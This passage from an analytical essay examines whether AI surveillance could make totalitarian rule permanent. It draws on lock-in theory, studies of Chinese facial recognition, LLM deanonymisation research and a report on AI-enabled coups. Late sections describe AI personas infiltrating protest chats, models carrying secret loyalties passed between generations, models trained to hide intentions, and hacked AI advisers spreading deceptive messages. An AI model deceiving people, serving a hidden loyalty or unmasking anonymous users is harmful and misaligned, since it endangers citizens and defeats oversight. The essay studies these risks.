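Those leaders had lost faith partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can shield its future leaders from such examples by cutting itself off, as North Korea has, but then it stops learning from the rest of the world and falls behind. Eventually its neighbours could overthrow it at little risk. Caplan's worst case is a totalitarian world government, which would face neither problem. Nobody inside it could point to a better-run country, and it could stagnate without becoming weaker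 than a rival.

Three main cases are little evidence for this much theory. Caplan himself counts the whole collapse of the Soviet bloc as basically one observation.

### Telescreens and brain scans

According to Caplan, a device like Orwell's telescreen would make it easier to root out dissent but "is unlikely to make totalitarianism last longer". Totalitarian states kept their populations quiet without telescreens. After Stalin, jailing a few thousand dissidents a year was enough. The main danger to these regimes was a secret sceptic who rose to the top of the party and then changed course, and Caplan thought better surveillance would do little to expose such people.

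He worried more about other inventions. Brain scans might reveal what party members really think, and drugs might make people docile without making them much less productive. A government could test people's genes for traits such as individualism and keep carriers out of the party, or breed citizens for loyalty. Life extension would also help, because a dictator like Stalin would not need a successor if he did not die.

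Caplan's dismissal of surveillance is sound for a camera that police check occasionally, but less convincing for an AI system that interprets every conversation an official has over forty years. He treated surveillance and mind-reading as separate technologies, and such a system would fall somewhere between them. It would not read minds, but most sceptics confide in a spouse or friend at some point, and the few who never do may still reveal their doubts through what they read or whom they promote.

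### Later accounts of permanence

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes a dozen possible futures in *Life 3.0* (2017). In the one he calls "1984", a state run by humans uses surveillance to enforce a ban on research leading to superintelligence. If the ban succeeds, it also removes one of the usual threats to a regime, new technology that upsets the balance of power.

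In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord counts an "unrecoverable dystopia" as an existential catastrophe, alongside extinction and a permanent collapse of civilisation. Billions of people might still be alive, but humanity would have lost its chance of a good future. Ord describes three ways this could happen: a whole population could mistakenly want such a world, people could be unable to coordinate their way out of a world that nobody wants, or a small group could force the dystopia on everybody else. Surveillance matters most in the third case. Ord gives no separate probability for dystopia in his table of risks.

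*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) explains in detail how an institution could become permanent. It argues that permanence would be feasible with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. It says little about how likely permanence is.

Their argument has three parts. The founders of the institution must preserve their goals, which they could do by storing whole artificial minds that know how to apply those goals to new cases. Digital error correction would protect the stored data. If each copy of a piece of data has an independent 1 percent chance of corruption, a majority vote among three copies has about a 0.03 percent chance of being wrong, and a vote among five has about a 0.001 percent chance.

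The machines must also keep acting on the goals. If their values might drift with experience, the institution could consult a freshly reset copy before each important decision, or let many copies vote. Finally, the institution must be able to defend itself. If it starts with uncontested military and economic dominance, the three researchers think it could last for millions of years on Earth and, more likely than not, trillions in space, unless it encounters aliens.

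Surveillance comes in at this last stage, and in the extreme version one loyal AI system watches each person constantly. The paper quotes a rental price of about US$10 an hour for hardware with roughly a human brain's computing power or more. Watching one person for sixteen hours a day would cost about US$58,000 a year, and watching 8.2 billion people would cost roughly four times the world's output. But the paper reports that the price of computation has historically fallen 6-fold to 300-fold per decade. At those rates, the cost would reach Bostrom's US$140 per person in 11 to 34 years.

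The institution might need far less surveillance than this. It would have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a rival power or escaping into space. It would probably not have to suppress forbidden ideas, because a strike cannot threaten rulers who do not need the strikers' work. In this account, rule becomes permanent mainly because the machines that run the state are loyal, so the state could leave most of its subjects' conversations unmonitored.

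Finnveden and his co-authors are less sure about preventing drift than about storing data or fending off rebels. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but admit they cannot identify and exclude every possible source of drift. In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), Holden Karnofsky names lock-in as one of the weakest points of his series of essays on AI and calls his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* supplies much of the missing detail, but today's systems are only a few years old, so nobody can use them to test a claim about machine behaviour over a million years.

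### What the published probabilities measure

Caplan estimates a 5 percent chance that "a world totalitarian government" will arise within the next thousand years and then last at least another thousand. He also says how his estimate would change under various conditions.

| Condition | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, with parents free to decide | 3% |
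| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of countries does not fall in 1,000 years | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

None of Caplan's conditions concerns surveillance. In his estimates, the risk varies about threefold depending on who controls genetic screening, and 250-fold depending on the number of countries. If outcomes with fewer countries are at least as risky as outcomes with no decrease, his figures also imply that the chance of a single world state is at most about 20 percent. A higher chance would push the total risk above his overall estimate of 5 percent.

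These numbers partly conflict with Bostrom's case for stronger global governance. Caplan fears that exaggerated doomsday worries will lead people to accept a world government that later turns totalitarian, but states could share a monitoring standard without merging. Caplan also reports that Bostrom raised the possibility that one country could use an AI breakthrough to subjugate the rest. Caplan thought this highly implausible because modern communications would prevent the leading country from keeping its monopoly for long enough.

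He repeated the 5 percent figure in a 2008 Econlib post but did not want to frighten anybody, and said he had never lost a night's sleep over the scenario.

Stephen Clare's *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, published by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives a newer estimate that covers roughly the next century. Clare multiplies three guesses: a 25 percent chance that future technologies make it technically possible for a regime to entrench itself, a 25 percent chance that somebody then tries, and a 5 percent chance that the attempt succeeds. The product is 0.31 percent, or 1 in 320, which he rounds to about 1 in 330.

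Caplan and Clare estimate the probability of different events: Clare's, unlike Caplan's, does not require a world government or a thousand-year reign. If Caplan's 5 percent were spread evenly over the thousand years it covers, it would be about 0.5 percent per century, which is close to Clare's figure.

*David Althaus's Shortform* responded to an earlier version of the article and quoted its estimate as about 1 in 30,000, almost a hundred times lower than the present figure. Somebody may have read 0.003 as 0.003 percent, which would produce a gap of about that size. Clare may equally have changed his inputs, but the estimate is imprecise either way.

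Althaus, who studies risks from malevolent leaders, thinks it is much more likely, with a chance of perhaps more than 1 percent, that a totalitarian or fanatical regime will permanently control a substantial part of humanity's future but not all of it. Clare expects other countries to resist any would-be eternal dictator, but Althaus doubts this because autocracies often cooperate, as Germany, Italy and Japan did in the 1940s.

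Clare does not assign surveillance its own probability either, but includes it among several technologies behind the first guess. Even if perfect surveillance made entrenchment certain to be technically possible, raising that guess from 25 to 100 percent, the overall risk would rise only to 1.25 percent, because somebody would still have to try it and beat their rivals.

### Six ways to lose power

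Surveillance could help a regime last much longer without making it permanent. A hypothetical regime with a 2 percent chance of ending each year would last fifty years on average. Suppose that risk were split equally among six causes: popular uprising, defection by members of the elite, refusal by the security forces, a change of leader, economic failure and foreign pressure. If surveillance eliminated uprisings, the average would rise to sixty years. If it eliminated five of the six causes, the average would rise to 300 years, but the regime would still have only about a 3.5 percent chance of lasting a thousand. In reality the causes are not equal or independent, but permanent rule does require eliminating nearly all of them.

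Surveillance works best against planned uprisings. Organisers must recruit strangers, agree on a date and pass on messages, and each step leaves evidence that the state can record and interpret. Near-total surveillance would probably block most such plots, but it does less against crowds that form within hours because everybody is angry about the same thing. The Stasi was still close to its peak size when the Berlin Wall opened in November 1989. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) gives a more recent example from Iran, where millions of people took to the streets in January 2026 even though the state had installed AI-driven street cameras to catch women who broke its dress code. The regime survived by shooting protesters, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. Cameras can help police find protesters afterwards, which may delay the next uprising.

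Defectors in the elite are harder to catch. Plotters have to talk to each other, so surveillance could block plots like the one in 1964, when leading communists removed Khrushchev. But it would miss an official who keeps quiet until he is in charge. A ruler may also have the information and not use it. Mao didn't need AI surveillance to suspect Deng, whom he purged twice but left alive. Surveillance of the elite also creates a new danger for the ruler, because whoever runs it knows everybody's secrets.

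On 9 October 1989, some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the East German security forces did not fire on them. A ruler can use surveillance to remove officers who complain about the regime in advance, but not to predict reliably whether a loyal twenty-year-old will shoot at his neighbours, since he may not know himself until he receives the order. A regime can still fall this way as long as its security forces are human, though machines that obey every order might remove that possibility.

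Succession, which Caplan considered the main weakness, also remains a problem. Recording a dictator's colleagues may help him choose an heir, but it cannot constrain the heir after the dictator dies. Life extension would postpone the problem, though perhaps not by much. Finnveden and his co-authors cite an unpublished analysis by Anders Sandberg, who found that the average dictator would rule only four years longer if nobody aged. That average includes many rulers who fall in coups, so the figure could be much higher for dictators as secure as Stalin and Mao. Clare suggests that a dictator could instead leave an AI system in control, with orders to pursue his goals after his death.

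If Caplan is right, economic failure has brought down fewer totalitarian regimes than people think. Surveillance can delay the political consequences of a failing planned economy by catching people who organise strikes or food riots, though it does not make the economy grow. AI could also make rulers less vulnerable to economic failure. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores an extreme scenario in which machines do the work and the fighting, so rulers no longer depend on the size or productivity of their population and mass poverty does not weaken the state.

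Domestic surveillance is of little use against foreign pressure. It may catch spies and people who pass on foreign news, which would slow the loss of faith that Caplan describes. But it would not have stopped the armies that defeated Nazi Germany, Imperial Japan and the Khmer Rouge. A regime can protect itself from foreign pressure only by becoming much stronger than its rivals or by eliminating them.

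### Does facial recognition reduce unrest?

The main empirical study of AI and autocratic power is *AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Beraja, Kao and two colleagues. It matched records of social unrest in China with local government purchases from AI firms. According to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*, the data covered nearly 3 million procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019 and 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020, which were taken from GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports.

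The economists found that unrest in a locality led to more purchases of facial-recognition AI there. Whether the purchases then reduced unrest was harder to establish, because police buy equipment where they expect trouble. A simple comparison could make effective cameras look useless, or make cameras appear to have stopped protests that would have died down anyway. The economists therefore used the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest but is outside police control. Weather that favoured protest produced less unrest in areas that had already bought more facial recognition.

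This is fairly good evidence that facial recognition, or something that came with it, suppresses protest. An area that bought the technology may also have trained more police or improved its censorship, and the weather comparison cannot fully separate the effects of these changes from the effect of facial recognition. The study also measures unrest by counting news reports, so the count would fall if a local government got better at hiding protests.

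The economists also found that firms with these government contracts went on to innovate more, for commercial customers as well as the state. This may be their most important result on whether totalitarian rule could be permanent. Caplan expected repression to leave a country technologically behind, and so vulnerable to its neighbours. If spending on repression instead stimulates innovation in a leading industry, it reduces one of the pressures that used to weaken such regimes.

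The 2021 version of *AI-tocracy*, by Beraja, Kao and colleagues, concludes that AI innovation "entrenches the regime". "Entrenches" is too strong a word for what the data can show. The study covers only China, over a few years in which the government stayed in power. It can compare places with more and fewer protests, but it cannot estimate how much facial recognition lowers the chance of a regime falling, because it includes no case of one that fell. In November 2022, after the period studied, protests against pandemic controls broke out in several Chinese cities at once.

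### The threshold dilemma

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that no AI system can give a ruler the control he hopes for. A system that predicts who is dangerous produces a score, and somebody has to choose the score that triggers action. If the threshold is low, the police harass many innocent people, who become resentful, and if it is high, the police miss real opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma and say that better engineering will never remove it.

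The problem is worse when real threats are rare, as they were for Bostrom's freedom officers. In one example from the two researchers, a system scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats. If it is 99 percent accurate, it will catch nearly all ten but also flag about 10,000 innocent people. The researchers write that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic, but that is true only for a fixed error rate, which better models can lower. The table assumes that the system still catches all ten.

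| Innocent people wrongly flagged | Number per million | Genuine threats among all flags |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 1 in 1,001 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 in 101 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 1 in 11 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 1 in 2 |

A secret police force could do little with the results in the first row. In the third row, it would have to investigate 110 people per million, which the Stasi could have managed comfortably. The dilemma still exists at that point, but it is no longer much of a problem for the ruler. Cheap AI could also examine each flagged person more closely before the police get involved. This helps only if the second check uses new evidence, because a model that rereads the same messages will tend to repeat its mistakes.

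Anastasopoulos and Lian have better reasons for thinking that progress will stall before the bottom row. People who know that the state looks for certain words or routes stop using them, so a model trained on last year's dissidents searches for behaviour that dissidents now avoid. A model also cannot detect a threat that does not exist yet. A shopkeeper who joins a riot after an official takes his licence may have had no rebellious thoughts a month earlier.

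Their Chinese examples fit the theory less well than they suggest. During the pandemic, China gave residents green, yellow or red health codes that determined where they could go. The codes angered people, and Beijing abruptly dropped most controls in December 2022 after the protests. But the system classified people by infection risk, not loyalty. In Henan province in 2022, officials reportedly turned codes red to stop bank customers from travelling to a protest. The officials knew whom they wanted to stop, so a more accurate model would not have prevented this deliberate abuse.

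The more serious difficulty is their assumption that false positives are politically damaging. They may be for a government that wants its citizens to believe it is fair. But Stalin's police killed and imprisoned enormous numbers of people who had never opposed him, and as Caplan points out, his rule was very secure. Random terror can even help a ruler by making people too afraid to object. A regime like that would set the threshold very low and accept the false positives. The dilemma therefore constrains today's authoritarian states, which have economies and reputations to protect, more than the totalitarian regimes that Caplan feared.

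The two researchers concede that AI helps rulers recognise known individuals, filter predictable content and sort leads for human analysts. These abilities may be enough for a regime that only needs to keep its opponents from organising. Unlike Bostrom's panopticon, a dictatorship can survive missing thousands of its targets.

### What frightened people tell their rulers

According to an older argument, fear makes dictators ignorant. Caplan writes that people in totalitarian states hesitate to report bad news because warning of a disaster comes close to dissent. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for the related habit of professing loyalty while hiding a grievance. As more people do this, a ruler knows less about how much support he has.

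Anastasopoulos and Lian expect AI to further distort the information that reaches leaders. Local officials suppress alerts when the central government demands stability and inflate them when it demands vigilance. Companies that sell surveillance software overstate its reliability. The software then turns the distorted figures into a precise score, which leaders trust more than they would trust a nervous official.

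Near-total surveillance could avoid some of this, because the ruler would no longer depend on what subordinates chose to report. During Mao's Great Leap Forward, officials inflated harvest figures while about 30 million people starved. Satellites and sensors in granaries would have exposed the shortage even if officials were too afraid to report it.

Loyalty is different because people can fake it. East Germans who believed that the Stasi listened to their telephone calls could still speak frankly on a walk in the woods, where an informer might hear the truth. If every walk were recorded too, people would learn to hide their views there as well. Wider surveillance could therefore leave a ruler knowing more about what his subjects do but less about what they would do if they thought the regime was weakening.

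Ignorance of this kind makes mistakes more likely, but mistakes bring down a regime only if somebody can exploit them. Stalin's misjudgement of Hitler nearly destroyed the Soviet Union because a German army was on the border. A totalitarian world government would have no neighbours, so it might misread its subjects for centuries without losing power.

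## Predictions that AI will replace human watchers

Phones, cameras and online services already record far more than any police force could examine. Between 2023 and 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier, the software billionaire Larry Ellison and the journalist James Ball each predicted that AI would do the examining. Schneier warned against it, Ellison told financial analysts it would make people behave better, and Ball described how an American government could use it to stop a protest. Their predictions require only software that can do this work, whereas Bostrom's and Caplan's scenarios involve a city-destroying weapon or a world government.

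### Following people and listening to them

Schneier, a security technologist who teaches at Harvard, made his prediction in *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying* (December 2023). He uses the example of a private detective to distinguish surveillance from spying. A detective who puts someone under surveillance reports where that person went, whom they talked to and what they bought. A detective who spies on them, by bugging their house and tapping their phone, reports what they said. The internet made surveillance cheap because phones log locations, credit cards log purchases and apps log contacts. Spying stayed expensive because somebody still had to listen to the conversations and make sense of them.

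A language model can summarise an hour-long meeting in a page, or sort millions of conversations by topic. An agency that stores conversations would no longer have to choose its targets in advance. It could ask who has discussed a subject in the past month, or whether anybody told a suspect to do what he did. It could look for an organisation by finding someone who gives similar instructions to several people and tracing who they pass the instructions on to. These searches could include conversations from before anyone suspected the speakers.

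Conversations are much cheaper to interpret than video. If a person says, hears and writes 30,000 words a day, or about 40,000 tokens, a model could read all of it for about US$1.50 a year. This uses the price assumed above for Bostrom's freedom tags, US$0.10 per million tokens. Interpreting video of the same person would cost US$210 a year. Turning speech into text costs extra, but a government that could not afford to watch everyone on video might still easily afford to monitor what they say and write.

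Schneier's sample questions vary a lot in difficulty. If a model looks for talk of a rent strike and misses one conversation in ten, the police still get a good picture of who is interested. "Find everyone who is plotting a crime" is harder because the model must pick out a few plotters among millions of people who joke, exaggerate or write thrillers. Schneier concedes that the tools miss important things and get others wrong, but replies that humans do too, and that AI tools are improving quickly and can run in millions of copies. But every copy makes the same mistakes, so a model that misinterprets a slang phrase does so in every conversation in the country, whereas an officer who made that mistake would accuse only a few people.

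The prediction also depends on someone recording what people say. Schneier writes that voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa are always listening but that "the conversations just aren't being saved yet". His argument about how AI could interpret speech is good, but ordinary speech at home is still not being collected.

He gives no date, so nobody can show that his forecast is late. In 2023 he wrote, "We are about to enter the era of mass spying". *AI and Spying* (2026), a law-journal version, repeats the sentence unchanged.

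In *The age of spying* (2026), Kobe Yank-Jacobs argues that AI will go beyond summarising and infer things people never said. Some researchers claim to detect illness from tone of voice, and recent models can work out where somebody took a photograph. An analyst can check a summary against the recording, but the file may contain nothing to confirm or refute an inference, such as a guess about someone's health.

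### Ellison's pitch to analysts

Oracle, which sells databases and cloud computing, held a meeting for financial analysts on 12 September 2024. Ellison, its co-founder, chairman and chief technology officer, answered questions for over an hour. *Oracle Chairman looks forward to a time of total surveillance* (Bicheno, 2024) reports that he kept steering his answers back to Oracle's products. One was a police body camera permanently connected to Oracle's cloud.

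Ellison said AI would monitor video and report any problem. According to Business Insider, he meant video from security, police body, doorbell and dashboard cameras. He said drones would follow fleeing cars, so police would not need high-speed chases, and AI cameras would help lock down schools against attackers. He expected police to behave well because they would always be watched, and said "citizens will be on their best behavior" for the same reason. Ellison concluded that such uses of AI would make the world a better place, but TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Oracle co-founder Larry Ellison* later wrongly presented his remarks as a dire warning about privacy.

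Under his idea of privacy, an officer who needs the toilet can ask Oracle to turn the camera off, but the camera keeps recording. Oracle stores the footage out of sight, and someone with a court order can still retrieve it. Because everything is recorded, the officer's privacy depends entirely on the rules about who can see the footage.

Watching police officers is probably affordable already. Under the earlier assumptions about video, an eight-hour shift produces 2.9 million tokens, which would cost 29 cents to interpret. Officers are also easy to identify because they are on duty, in uniform and known by name.

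The behavioural claim is less certain. *Larry Ellison predicts rise of the modern surveillance state* (Hetzner, 2024) cites Danny Torres, a Miami-Dade officer who used excessive force while arresting the football player Tyreek Hill, although his colleagues were wearing body cameras. One case cannot show that cameras have no effect, since nobody counts the officers who held back because of them. Ellison could also reply that ordinary body cameras are a poor test of his idea, because an officer who expects a review only after a complaint has less to fear than one whose camera reports him within a minute.

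That reply assumes somebody acts on the report. Ellison said the AI would send it to "the appropriate person", but if that person is a sergeant who approves of the beating, nothing changes. For citizens, what counts as good behaviour also depends on who writes the rules, since the same system could report a robbery or an illegal assembly.

Ellison was speaking to people who advise investors on Oracle's shares, and Oracle would sell more to police forces if they all needed constant video analysis. That gives him a reason to overstate how well the system would work, though he could still be right, and he may know more about what police want to buy than most of his critics. The reported remarks contain no date, accuracy rate or number of cameras, so they are closer to a statement of business intent than to a forecast.

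### Ball's protest

Ball reported on Edward Snowden's leaks about the US National Security Agency (NSA) for the *Guardian*. In August 2026 he published *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (2026) in Transformer, a publication about AI. It opens with a hypothetical sequence of events in the United States:

1. The government sends immigration agents into another city, or federal agents to "observe" polling stations, and residents start to organise.
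2. Federal agencies compare the social media accounts that announce protests with commercial data they have bought, which Ball describes as legal. A single login to a shop or delivery service can tie an anonymous account to a name and perhaps a home address.
3. The FBI has been running hundreds of AI personas in different cities, officially to monitor foreign interference. After months of posting, these personas have earned enough trust to enter the protesters' Signal and Telegram groups, where they collect meeting places, times and careless remarks.
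4. The agencies match usernames in the groups to real people, with their online histories and purchases.
5. Police load selected people into facial-recognition and location systems, which raise an alert when one of them crosses a police line.
6. Police make mass arrests for conspiracy, obstructing officers and whatever else they find.

The scenario covers all four stages, from recording messages to arresting the people who wrote them. The government needs the personas inside the group to read its messages, because Signal encrypts them between users' phones. Organisers could respond by admitting only people they have met in person. This would keep them safe from the personas but slow recruitment, which might suit the government almost as well as having the personas inside.

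Ball's government does not need near-total surveillance. Suppose 200 people are organising a march that 50,000 would join. If the police identify and arrest half the organisers, the march may well collapse, even though the system has missed the other 100 and collected no information about nearly all the marchers.

He attaches a much broader claim to the scenario, that whether Americans have all-pervasive surveillance "is now a matter of policy and budget priorities alone" and no longer depends on when the technology arrives. The scenario could be realistic even if this claim is false. Researchers have tested some of the abilities involved, and the evidence is strongest for identification.

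### Putting names to anonymous accounts

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, gave language models descriptions of people, based on their online posts or interviews. The models then searched the web for each person's real name. To be able to check the answers, the researchers mostly chose people who had revealed their identity online. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers before the test. The models could decline to guess.

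| People to identify | Number | Correctly identified (recall) | Guesses that were right (precision) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users who had linked to their LinkedIn page | 338 | 67% | 90% |
| Reddit users in academic forums | 25 | 52% | 72% |
| Reddit users who had asked for career advice | 36 | 25% | 90% |
| Scientists who had described past research in an anonymised interview | 33 | 27% | 82% |

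Each attempt cost between US$1 and US$4, so attempts on 10,000 protest accounts would cost US$10,000 to US$40,000. If the Hacker News results held for these accounts, police would get about 6,700 correct names and 740 wrong ones.

The researchers also built a cheaper system for searching large numbers of profiles. One model extracts facts such as jobs and hobbies from a person's posts, and a search finds similar profiles. More capable models then compare the best candidates and estimate how likely a match is. The system was tested on matching 987 LinkedIn profiles to accounts in a pool of about 89,000 Hacker News users. At a setting where 99 percent of its guesses were right, it found 45 percent of the accounts, while an older statistical method found 0.1 percent.

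Language models improve deanonymisation most when the data are messy prose, the kind protesters write, and less when the data are already in a neat table. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026), Ko, Jeong and colleagues tested AI agents on sparse film ratings from the Netflix Prize, a dataset that researchers first deanonymised long before language models. The agents identified 79 percent of the people, compared with 56 percent for an older method.

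The risk of being identified also depends on how much a person writes. Lermen and colleagues tried to link users' accounts across different film forums. With 90 percent of their guesses correct, they matched 3 percent of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48 percent of those who had mentioned at least ten. Someone who has posted daily for years is at much greater risk than someone who opened an account last week to ask where to meet.

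### From a selected sample to a population

Lermen and his colleagues acknowledge that their recall figures may be too high for real anonymous accounts, because people who link to their LinkedIn page from a Hacker News profile make little effort to stay anonymous. Their interview test was also selective, covering only the 33 of 125 scientists in the dataset who had talked about their past research.

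In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) searched all 1,250 interviews in the same collection, most of them with people in ordinary jobs. They kept a match only if the same name came up in at least three of four runs. 43 interviews (3.4 percent) passed, and nobody has confirmed those names. The two results are not directly comparable, because Wen and Li used a small model and a stricter check. But much of the gap probably comes from who was interviewed, since papers and university pages make scientists easy to find.

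Wen and Li then generated 822 artificial interviews from public facts about real people, so they knew every answer. The five best set-ups named the right person in 47 to 48 percent of cases. On average, the models confidently and correctly named 51 percent of professors but only 6 percent of actors, who share their film credits with large casts. Wen and Li warn that these figures are not estimates of the risk to the whole population, because everyone in the test had a public profile online.

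Two of the five best set-ups used models whose weights anyone can download, so a government can run one of these even if a company refuses to sell its own model for surveillance.

Precision also falls when many of the people in a search have no match to find. Suppose a police force searches a database for the owners of anonymous accounts, and only a share π of the owners are in it. Let T be the share of those owners whom the software names correctly, M the share whom it confuses with somebody else, and F the share of missing owners for whom it names someone anyway. Lermen and his colleagues give the formula:

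Precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

The table assumes that T is 50 percent and that M and F are both 1 percent.

| Owners who are in the database | Names that are right |
|---|---|
| All | 98% |
| 1 in 10 | 83% |
| 1 in 100 | 33% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% |

The software is equally good in every row. The police can reduce false matches by accepting only the most confident guesses. Lermen and his colleagues estimate that even if only one owner in 10,000 had a match, their system could find 9 percent of the owners who had one, with 90 percent precision.

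This estimate is weakly supported because it requires F to be about one in a million, and the researchers tested only about 5,000 people without a match. The system must have made no false guesses among them at that setting, but zero errors in 5,000 attempts is also consistent with a true rate of 6 in 10,000. At that rate, only about 1.5 percent of the names would be right.

### One-minute clips

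For video, the published tests are further from what Ellison described. In *Benchmarking Compact VLMs for Clip-Level Surveillance Anomaly Detection Under Weak Supervision*, Borodin, Kondrashov and colleagues (2026) concluded that small models that take in both images and text become dependable at detecting unusual events in single CCTV clips after some extra training. *Thinking with Cameras* (2026) presents a larger test collection of 14,133 surveillance videos in ten event categories. The videos average about a minute each and total 234 hours, which is about as much as one street camera records in ten days.

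A good score on short clips is decent evidence that AI can notice fights and car crashes, but weak evidence that it can follow a person's plans over weeks. A clip can show a man putting down a bag, for example, but telling whether he forgot it, is coming back for it or left it there on purpose requires knowing what happened before and after.

Continuous monitoring also multiplies mistakes. *I want the deal that the US government got* quotes a court brief in which employees of OpenAI and Google put the number of surveillance cameras in the United States at about 70 million in 2018. Running continuously, they would record about 100 billion minutes of video a day. If software raised a false alarm in 1 percent of those minutes, there would be a billion false alarms daily. At a rate of one in a million, there would be 100,000 a day, or one per camera about every two years, and roughly 2,100 reviewers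 could handle them at ten minutes each. Only the system with the lower error rate would be practical for police, but a test on a few thousand clips could not reliably distinguish it from the other.

### Policy and budget

Ball is right that money could now buy attention on a scale that was previously impossible, since no government could have afforded to hire several watchers for every citizen. At the same assumed price for video, interpreting the output of 70 million cameras around the clock would cost about US$22 billion a year, a large sum but one the US government could afford.

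He is also largely right about people who post a lot under a pseudonym. Identifying many of them costs a few dollars each, with tools anyone can use. Whether an agency identifies them depends mainly on its rules and priorities.

The claim fails for surveillance of everybody. A tenfold change in the price of tokens would change the budget from US$22 billion to about US$2 billion or US$220 billion, so the budget depends on technical progress. An agency can also hire more human reviewers, but that doesn't correct the software's errors, because the reviewers never see a plotter the software overlooks. The software also has little to analyze when somebody writes almost nothing online.

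Policy determines how many errors are acceptable. A list on which one name in ten is wrong is of little use to a prosecutor who must convince a jury, but a government that only wants to keep people at home for a weekend could detain everyone on it and release them on Monday. So technology too unreliable for ordinary policing may already be good enough for the government in Ball's scenario.

### What the NSA had to show for its data

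The strongest historical evidence against these predictions comes from the NSA. Keith Alexander, its director when Snowden leaked its documents in 2013, wanted to "collect it all". After the leaks, the agency had to justify its mass collection to Congress. Ball writes that, after spending billions of dollars, it could show only that the system had helped catch someone who sent US$8,500 to al-Shabab, a Somali terrorist group. The agency may have kept other successes secret, but it had good reason to publicise them when Congress was deciding whether to let the collection continue.

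Ball's explanation is that the NSA collected more than it could analyse. If so, language models remove that limit, because they can read, translate and summarise material that analysts never reached, and connect it with other files. He thinks London's cameras have the same problem, since nobody watches the footage even when someone whose bicycle was stolen wants it checked.

But the al-Shabab case came from a programme that collected phone records, which listed numbers, times and durations but not what the callers said. In Schneier's terms this was surveillance, not spying, and it recorded no conversations that a language model could summarise. Schneier told Malwarebytes that the mass-spying equivalent of "collect it all" means collecting different things. The NSA's poor results are therefore weak evidence about what an agency could learn from the conversations themselves.

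Another likely reason for the poor results, which language models do not remove, is that terrorist plotters are so rare that false leads far outnumber real ones, as they did for Bostrom's freedom officers. Protesters are much more common. Suppose 10,000 people in a city of a million plan to join a march. A system that detects 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else produces 9,000 correct names and 9,900 wrong ones. A tool that is nearly useless against terrorism can therefore be quite effective against a protest movement.

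## Surveillance in AI-enabled coup scenarios

The government in Ball's scenario still needs analysts to match the names and police officers to make the arrests, and any of them could refuse or call a journalist. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, describes how a head of state, a general or the chief executive of an AI company could seize a country using AI systems in place of human supporters. These systems would take over many jobs, including surveillance.

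The three researchers assume AI that outperforms top human experts at the skills that matter for seizing power, such as weapons design, strategic planning and hacking. In April 2025 they considered such AI far beyond existing systems, but noted that many researchers and industry leaders thought it plausible within five or ten years.

The description of Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview with Davidson, *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, puts the likelihood of an AI-enabled coup at 10 percent over the next 30 years. Clare estimated the likelihood of stable totalitarianism at about 0.3 percent over roughly a century. Both estimates can be right only if at most about one in thirty such coups leads to stable totalitarianism.

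### Loyalty and access

One of the report's three risk factors is singular loyalty, where an AI system obeys one person or a small group ahead of the law. In one example, an army rushes to buy robot soldiers during a crisis, and the head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both him and the law, but nobody specifies which comes first, so in some situations the robots will carry out his illegal orders.

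A system with a secret loyalty appears to serve its institution but works for somebody else. Executives at AI companies are in the best position to create one. An executive whose AI systems have replaced the research staff could tell them to build the loyalty into the next generation of models. Each generation would then pass the loyalty on to the next, until it reached the systems that armies buy. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that this would be very difficult today. Researchers have trained models to hide their intentions, but the deception is basic and easy to discover, and producing it takes a lot of technical work.

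Exclusive access means that a few people control AI far more capable than anyone else's. Rising costs could leave only one or two developers at the frontier, or a government could merge developers into a single project. Inside a company, executives might keep the most dangerous capabilities to themselves on security grounds.

The report describes six main paths to a seizure of power.

| Path | How the plotters succeed | Are military robots already in service? |
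|---|---|---|
| Flawed command structure | Robots obey one leader even when his orders are illegal | Yes |
| Secret loyalty | Robots obey somebody outside the chain of command | Yes |
| Hacking | Plotters disable some military systems and take over others | Yes |
| Secret build-up | AI designs and builds a private robot force without human workers | No |
| Executive coup | A head of state removes the checks on his power one by one | No |
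| Military coup | Officers hack the army's AI adviser, which tells other units that the coup has already won | No |

Davidson qualified parts of this in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. He thinks singular loyalty could be enough for an executive coup, because a president with an obedient robot army would not need a clever strategy. He finds it "a lot less clear" that exclusive access would be enough without loyal systems in the army and government. He also considers coups by companies more speculative, because there are few precedents beyond cases like the American fruit company that arranged a coup in a poor country.

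### Fewer people to say no

The last path in the table relies on a theory of coups that Davidson takes from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers do not want to fight each other, so most join whichever side they expect to win. Plotters capture the radio station because they need every unit to believe the others have already accepted the new government. This helps explain how small forces have succeeded. Davidson and colleagues cite coups by 150 soldiers in Gabon, 60 in Dahomey (now Benin) and 10 in Ghana.

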